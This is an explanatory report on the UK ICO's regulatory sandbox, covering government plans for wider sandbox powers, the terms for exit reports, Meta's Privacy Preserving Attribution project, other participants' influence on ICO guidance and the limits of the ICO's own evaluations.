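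Open Rights Group also doubts that the ICO is already strict enough. In its *Reset the ICO* campaign, the group counts one case of "regulatory action" from 25,582 complaints in 2024. It calls for the ICO to be protected from government interference and for an end to the "revolving door" with large technology companies. The figure doesn't measure how the ICO treats sandbox participants, and the ICO also learns of breaches in ways other than complaints. But if formal action is rare for everyone, comfort from enforcement may be worth less to a participant than it sounds.

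The regulator's independence would be at particular risk if ministers chose which rules to lift and for whom, because the regulator has to police government departments, which are large users of personal data. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, told Duball in 2025 that government pressure to respond to the growth agenda was unprecedented. The regulator kept its independent oversight when it became the Information Commission, according to DCMS, but a new law could still give ministers control over exemptions.

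### The government's position

The government was already proposing wider sandbox powers before the ICO reported. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a sandbox for AI products that existing regulation hinders. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposed targeted changes to rules, with safeguards and careful monitoring. In its announcement, *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*, the government left open whether it or the regulators should run the lab, and said that exclusions would include consumer protection and safety provisions. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that the powers would come with robust safeguards for fundamental rights and safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She did not say which data protection rules, if any, the government could relax while keeping that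 promise.

The version of the lab launched in June 2026 does not relax any rules. According to the ICO (2026), regulators, including the ICO itself, explain how existing law applies to new uses of AI, starting with legal and conveyancing services.

Ministers planned to take the stronger powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill. The government guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) described powers to modify or disapply legislation temporarily so that approved businesses could test products in the live market. If an approach proved safe and effective in a test, the government could make the change permanent. The law firm Osborne Clarke said the bill would also let ministers give "strategic steers" to regulators. That could add to the concern about independence if the power extended to the Information Commission.

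Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Starmer's government had opened a separate review of data regulation in July, and Osborne Clarke's *Data law* (2026) said it was unclear whether the new government would pursue it. Figueiredo's *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (2026) said it was also unclear in August whether the government intended to legislate for the ICO's proposal.

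The new government has kept the general plan. On 7 September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the bill would provide sandboxing powers ready to use in 2027. The possible uses listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) include innovative medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technologies and autonomous vessels. They do not include exemptions from data protection law, so it is still unclear whether the regulator will get the scheme it examined.

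## What do exit reports contain, and what do they show?

When a project ends, the ICO normally publishes an exit report describing the product, the legal questions it raised and the ICO's views on them. The first two covered Heathrow Airport and Jisc, a not-for-profit that serves universities and colleges, according to Research Live's *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*.

The reports follow a standard layout. The introduction gives the date the participant was accepted, the focus area and the objectives from the sandbox plan, as in the ICO's *Our Future Health Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*. The ICO then describes the product, discusses each legal question and adds a closing statement. The product description relies heavily on the participant's account.

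### Who controls the contents

The ICO promises in its entry letter to share a draft exit report and let the participant comment before publication. Under clause 8.5 of the terms, however, it need only seek the participant's input "where reasonably possible" and try to take it into account, and it alone decides whether to publish, what to include and when. The clause applies however participation ends, so the ICO could also publish an account of a participant it had removed.

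An exit report can take months to appear after the sandbox work ends. The ICO and Meta finished work in April 2025, and the report was published that September. By July 2026, the ICO's list of 2025 exits linked to a report for every participant except Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck. Their projects involved systems for monitoring people in social care, and they left the sandbox in November 2025.

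Participants that want to protect commercial secrets must identify them in writing and explain why they are confidential. The ICO then agrees not to disclose them without consent, with several exceptions. For example, it may use them in anonymised form to develop public guidance. It may also make any disclosure that other terms permit, which arguably includes the exit report, since the ICO decides what the report contains. Participants should therefore check the draft report for confidential details, even those they have already marked.

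Freedom of information requests can also make a participant's work public, even if it is unfinished. The ICO will try to tell the participant about a request and apply any relevant exemptions, but it makes the final decision. Someone requested documents from the sandbox project of Smart Data Foundry, which was building a store of financial data for research. The ICO released the latest drafts it held, after removing information about a third party. It did not hold the final versions and could not confirm how much they had changed.

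### What participants may say

The ICO publishes each participant's name and a short description of its product, but restricts how participants publicise their involvement. Under clause 8.4, they need the ICO's specific written consent before telling any third party, including customers and the press, that they are in the sandbox. This rule still applies after they leave. They also need written permission to share the ICO's feedback with anyone except staff and advisers who keep it confidential. They may never suggest that the ICO has endorsed the product.

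These rules limit one benefit the ICO listed in its 2021 review, greater consumer trust in participating organisations. A start-up cannot simply mention the sandbox on its website or show an investor a favourable email from the team. The exit report is often the only detailed account outsiders can read, so its exact wording matters.

### Meta's system for measuring adverts

Meta used the sandbox to examine a method of attribution, the industry's term for measuring whether online adverts lead to sales. Companies often do this with third-party cookies, which let them recognise the same person on different websites. Meta designed its alternative, Privacy Preserving Attribution (PPA), to give advertisers totals without revealing what each person did.

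Suppose someone sees an advert for running shoes on a news site and buys a pair from a shop's website two days later. Under the design in the ICO's report on Meta, PPA would work in five stages:

1. When the person views or clicks the advert, the news site sends information about it to their device, which stores it.
2. When the person buys the shoes, the shop sends the device information about the purchase, including a value.
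3. If the purchase matches a stored advert, the shop receives an encrypted record from the device.
4. Two outside organisations, called helper parties, receive a batch of these records. Together they add up the results and include some random "noise".
5. The shop receives the totals, such as the number of sales that followed each advertising campaign.

In the fourth stage, each record reaches the helpers as two "secret shares", numbers that look random until someone combines them. A value of 1 could become 8,341 and −8,340. Each helper adds up only its own shares. Combining the two sums gives the right total, although neither helper has seen an individual record. The added noise then makes the total slightly wrong. If 40 people bought shoes after seeing the advert, the shop might see 38 or 43, which makes it harder to work out whether a particular person is in the data.

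The sandbox plan had five objectives. The ICO and Meta would establish how the designs worked, whether the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) applied, and which information was personal data. They would also consider how to balance privacy against useful results, and how to stop the organisations involved from misusing the system.

The ICO's clearest conclusion was that regulation 6 of PECR applied, because PPA stores information on people's devices and reads information from them. The regulation prohibits this without the person's consent unless an exception applies. In an early design, a random identifier stayed on the device only briefly, but the ICO said even temporary storage counts. It also found that the exception for storage strictly necessary to provide a service did not apply, because users do not need anyone to measure adverts. Regulation 6 covers all information,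 personal or not, so Meta could not avoid it by improving the encryption or adding more noise.

The ICO was a little less definite about the UK GDPR. It expected the first four stages to involve personal data, because PPA must distinguish one person's activity from another's until it produces the totals. Advertisers may also hold purchase records that they could misuse to identify people. A company with a few customers who each spend a lot would have the most reason to do this. The ICO thought the secret shares were pseudonymised data, which the law still protects.

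The final totals might be anonymous, but only if advertisers used them solely to measure campaigns and did not build up reports over time to learn about individuals. The privacy settings would also have to be strong enough and tested, and the helpers would have to avoid colluding. The ICO still thought that PPA, implemented properly, would carry lower data protection risks than third-party cookies.

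### What the Meta report left open

Meta wanted to know how strong the privacy settings should be. One setting, epsilon, controls the amount of noise. A smaller value means more noise and more privacy, but less accurate totals. Another, *k*, makes each person's record indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others. The ICO would not name acceptable values because they depend on the data and on what else an attacker might know. It suggested starting with strongly private settings and testing different values to find the lowest epsilon that still gave useful results. It also suggested a public register of the values organisations chose and why they chose them.

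Meta also had to decide how widely to apply its privacy budget, a limit on how much advertisers could learn about each person. Someone who used two browsers would have a separate budget in each, so an advertiser could learn more about them. An owner of several websites might combine what it learned from each, and a site's owner might split it into several domains to gain extra budgets. The ICO recommended extra limits across groups of sites and asked Meta to assess the remaining risks.

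The rules for the organisations running PPA were at an early stage. Meta proposed contracts forbidding the helpers to collude, with penalties ranging from audits to permanent exclusion. The ICO asked who would detect misuse and what would happen if two helpers merged. It also warned that Meta's position in the advertising market could raise competition issues if the rules restricted its rivals.

The project's scope did not include which organisations would be controllers or processors, or how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 might change the answer on consent. However, the ICO pointed to its draft guidance, which said that the Act's new exceptions for statistics and for a service's appearance did not cover online advertising.

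### From Meta's complaint to advice on the law

In the report's closing statement, Meta said it would keep developing PPA with the ICO's guidance in mind. But a month later, *Meta questions UK ICO's stance after cookie-alternative analysis* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Meta was disappointed by what it saw as a disconnect between the ICO's support for privacy-enhancing technologies and its conclusions. Meta thought the sandbox should promote innovation, not just provide compliance advice.

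Meta's complaint was partly about the law, which the ICO could not waive. But Meta had a point that a company has less reason to build PPA if it needs the same consent for it as for a tracking cookie. In its May advice to the government on online advertising, the ICO (2026) similarly said that PECR treats all online advertising alike, whatever the risk, and so leaves little incentive to invest in more private methods.

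The ICO advised that a new exception could allow attribution without consent. Companies would have to limit it to anonymised measurement and prevent tracking across sites, for instance with some of the browser-based systems then in development. They would still need consent for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online. The government decides whether to create the exception, and Lewis Silkin's *ICO advises government on consent-free route for low-risk online advertising* (2026) stressed that the existing rules still applied.

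It is hard to tell how much the sandbox influenced this advice. The ICO had said in its exit report that the Meta project contributed to its understanding of new advertising methods. But its advice also drew on 76 responses to a call for views, an industry workshop and citizens' juries in England, Scotland and Wales.

PPA's developers are still working on it through the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and now call it Attribution. Google plans to support it, according to AdExchanger's *Google pulls the plug on Topics, PAAPI and other major Privacy Sandbox*.

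### How firm are the ICO's conclusions?

The ICO tends to reach its firmest conclusions on narrow questions. Zamna, for example, checks travel documents for airlines and stores coded signals in place of passengers' names. The ICO concluded that the signals were pseudonymised, not anonymous, because the airlines held passport data that could link the signals back to passengers. It could reach that view from the design alone, whereas whether a whole product complies with the law also depends on how people use it after the project ends.

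The ICO has occasionally come close to saying that a participant's work complies with data protection law. FutureFlow, a start-up in the 2019 pilot, was designing a platform to help banks pool intelligence on financial crime without relying heavily on personal data. The ICO said that, on the information it had seen, it "appeared likely" that the platform processed transaction data securely and without breaching data protection law. It reached the same view on research that Tonic Analytics, a data analytics company, carried out in the sandbox for law enforcement purposes.

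In its 2021 review, however, the ICO said prospective partners could be confident that FutureFlow's operating model "is compliant". This is much stronger than the finding it was based on. A bank considering the platform would be safer relying on the finding's original wording and checking whether the product had changed. The current terms would forbid FutureFlow from making the stronger claim itself.

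The housing ministry, then called MHCLG, wanted to match its information with data from Blackpool Council and the Department for Work and Pensions to learn more about private renting in the town. The ICO gave it a checklist of points to consider when identifying and reducing risks, rather than informal steers, and hoped that other data-sharing projects could use the checklist too. The checklist is probably easier to reuse than a view on one product, but it does not establish whether the Blackpool project was lawful.

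Even the firmest conclusions in an exit report may not apply to other organisations. In the Meta report, the ICO warned that its views reflected its understanding of Meta's operations and might change if the law or Meta's practices changed. A company with a similar product can use the reasoning, but it still needs its own assessment.

### Effects on guidance and other organisations

Yoti's project influenced the ICO's general guidance. Yoti planned to estimate children's ages from their faces so that children's websites and games could keep adults out. This raised the question of when biometric data, such as measurements of a face, counts as "special category" data, which receives extra protection. Under the UK GDPR, it does when an organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely. Age estimation is a difficult case because the software analyses a face without needing to know whose it is.

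According to the ICO's 2024 review, Yoti's project helped the ICO reassess its guidance and amend its definition of when biometric data is special category data. The change matters to any organisation that analyses faces or voices for a purpose other than identification. It may have affected more organisations than Yoti's product did, though the ICO does not estimate how many.

The ICO credits other participants with smaller contributions:

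- FlyingBinary commented on an early design of the ICO's framework for considering children's best interests in online services.
- Zamna and Smart Data Foundry informed draft guidance on anonymisation and privacy-enhancing technologies.
- Onfido's work on bias in identity checks fed into guidance on AI.
- Thames Valley Police used the sandbox for a data-sharing project on serious violence. The ICO also worked with the Home Office to update the data protection passages in its guidance on the legal duty behind such projects.

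Some participants produced material for their own sectors. Jisc wrote a code of practice for universities that want to analyse students' activity to improve support services, with a template for assessing the risks. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021) describes legal work by the Gambling Commission that an industry trial of a "single customer view" of gamblers later built on. Six operators took part in the trial, including Bet365, Flutter and William Hill.

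These examples show that the sandbox's work can have influence beyond the sandbox, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the ICO. A project's influence is also hard to separate from that of consultations and other casework. In January 2026, the ICO's *Creating up to £233 million of economic value for businesses* described exit reports as part of a growing knowledge base with "positive multiplier effects". It did not include figures on how many organisations had read or used them.

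### What participants say about the service

The ICO's 2024 review includes feedback from the 14 organisations that took part after the pilot. The ICO asked for their views at several points:

| Stage | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 participants | Average score of 9.1 out of 10 |
| Planning | 13 participants | Average score of 9.7 out of 10 |
| After completion | 8 participants | All agreed or strongly agreed that they better understood how to make their innovation comply |

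The first two scores measure service quality, such as how quickly staff replied and how well they understood the product. The final survey is more relevant because participants answered it after receiving the advice. All eight respondents also said they were more confident about developing innovations that protect privacy. But the six participants who didn't respond might have had different experiences, and those who believe they understand the law may still fail to comply with it.

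Nearly all eight reported significant cost savings, for example on lawyers, consultants and staff time. Two estimated savings of between £100,000 and £499,999, and two estimated between £20,000 and £49,999. Together, the four estimates total between £240,000 and £1.1 million. This range is so wide that the figures are useful mainly as a sign that some participants valued the service highly.

A saving also depends on what the organisation would have spent otherwise. A company may have saved a large sum if it would have hired a law firm, but it saved no legal fees if it would have dropped the project. The ICO relied on participants' own estimates and had no comparison group. Unsuccessful applicants could have provided a rough one, but the ICO chooses the projects it considers most promising, and those might have done better even without the sandbox.

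The feedback from the pilot has similar weaknesses. The ICO surveyed participants after they applied, after they agreed their plans and before they left. It also asked some unsuccessful applicants for their views, but mainly to improve the service. In 2021 it claimed that satisfaction was consistently 90%, but did not give the number of replies. The more detailed comments were useful. For example, one participant wanted the main policy questions identified earlier, and the ICO began working on this.

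### Later evaluations

More recent figures cover a wide range of ICO services and don't show what the sandbox contributed. The ICO (2024) estimated that its support for businesses would enable up to about £140 million of value over five years. That total included guidance, digital tools and a business advice service as well as innovation services. By January 2026, its estimate had risen to £233 million.

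The ICO has also commissioned outside economic research on the proposed statutory sandbox. Contracts Finder (2026), the government's procurement database, lists the contract at £79,873. The research may help ministers decide whether to create the new scheme, but it is not an evaluation of the existing one.

Independent evaluation would be easier if each project began with a clear test of success. CIPL (2025) recommends that regulators define a sandbox's proposed outputs, expected outcomes and exit criteria. The ICO's plans already contain objectives and may include outcome measures, but an objective such as "consider the lawful basis" can be completed even if the product never launches.

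### What happened to the products

*Objective 2*, a chapter of the ICO's 2025/26 annual report, says the sandbox helped more than 25 organisations work through data protection problems to bring products to market. The chapter does not state how many of those products launched.

Outcomes varied between participants. Novartis offered the NHS its digital tool without the voice feature it had explored in the sandbox, because the pandemic had changed its priorities. FutureFlow later developed partnerships, which the ICO attributes partly to its favourable view. The Cancer Awareness Trust went into liquidation before the ICO published its report.

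Commercial success alone would be a poor measure of the sandbox. A product may fail for lack of money even if the ICO's advice was excellent, and an organisation may rightly abandon a product after learning that it cannot be made lawful. It would be more informative to ask each participant, a year or two after exit, whether it had launched the product, which advice it had followed and whether anyone had complained about its use of personal data.
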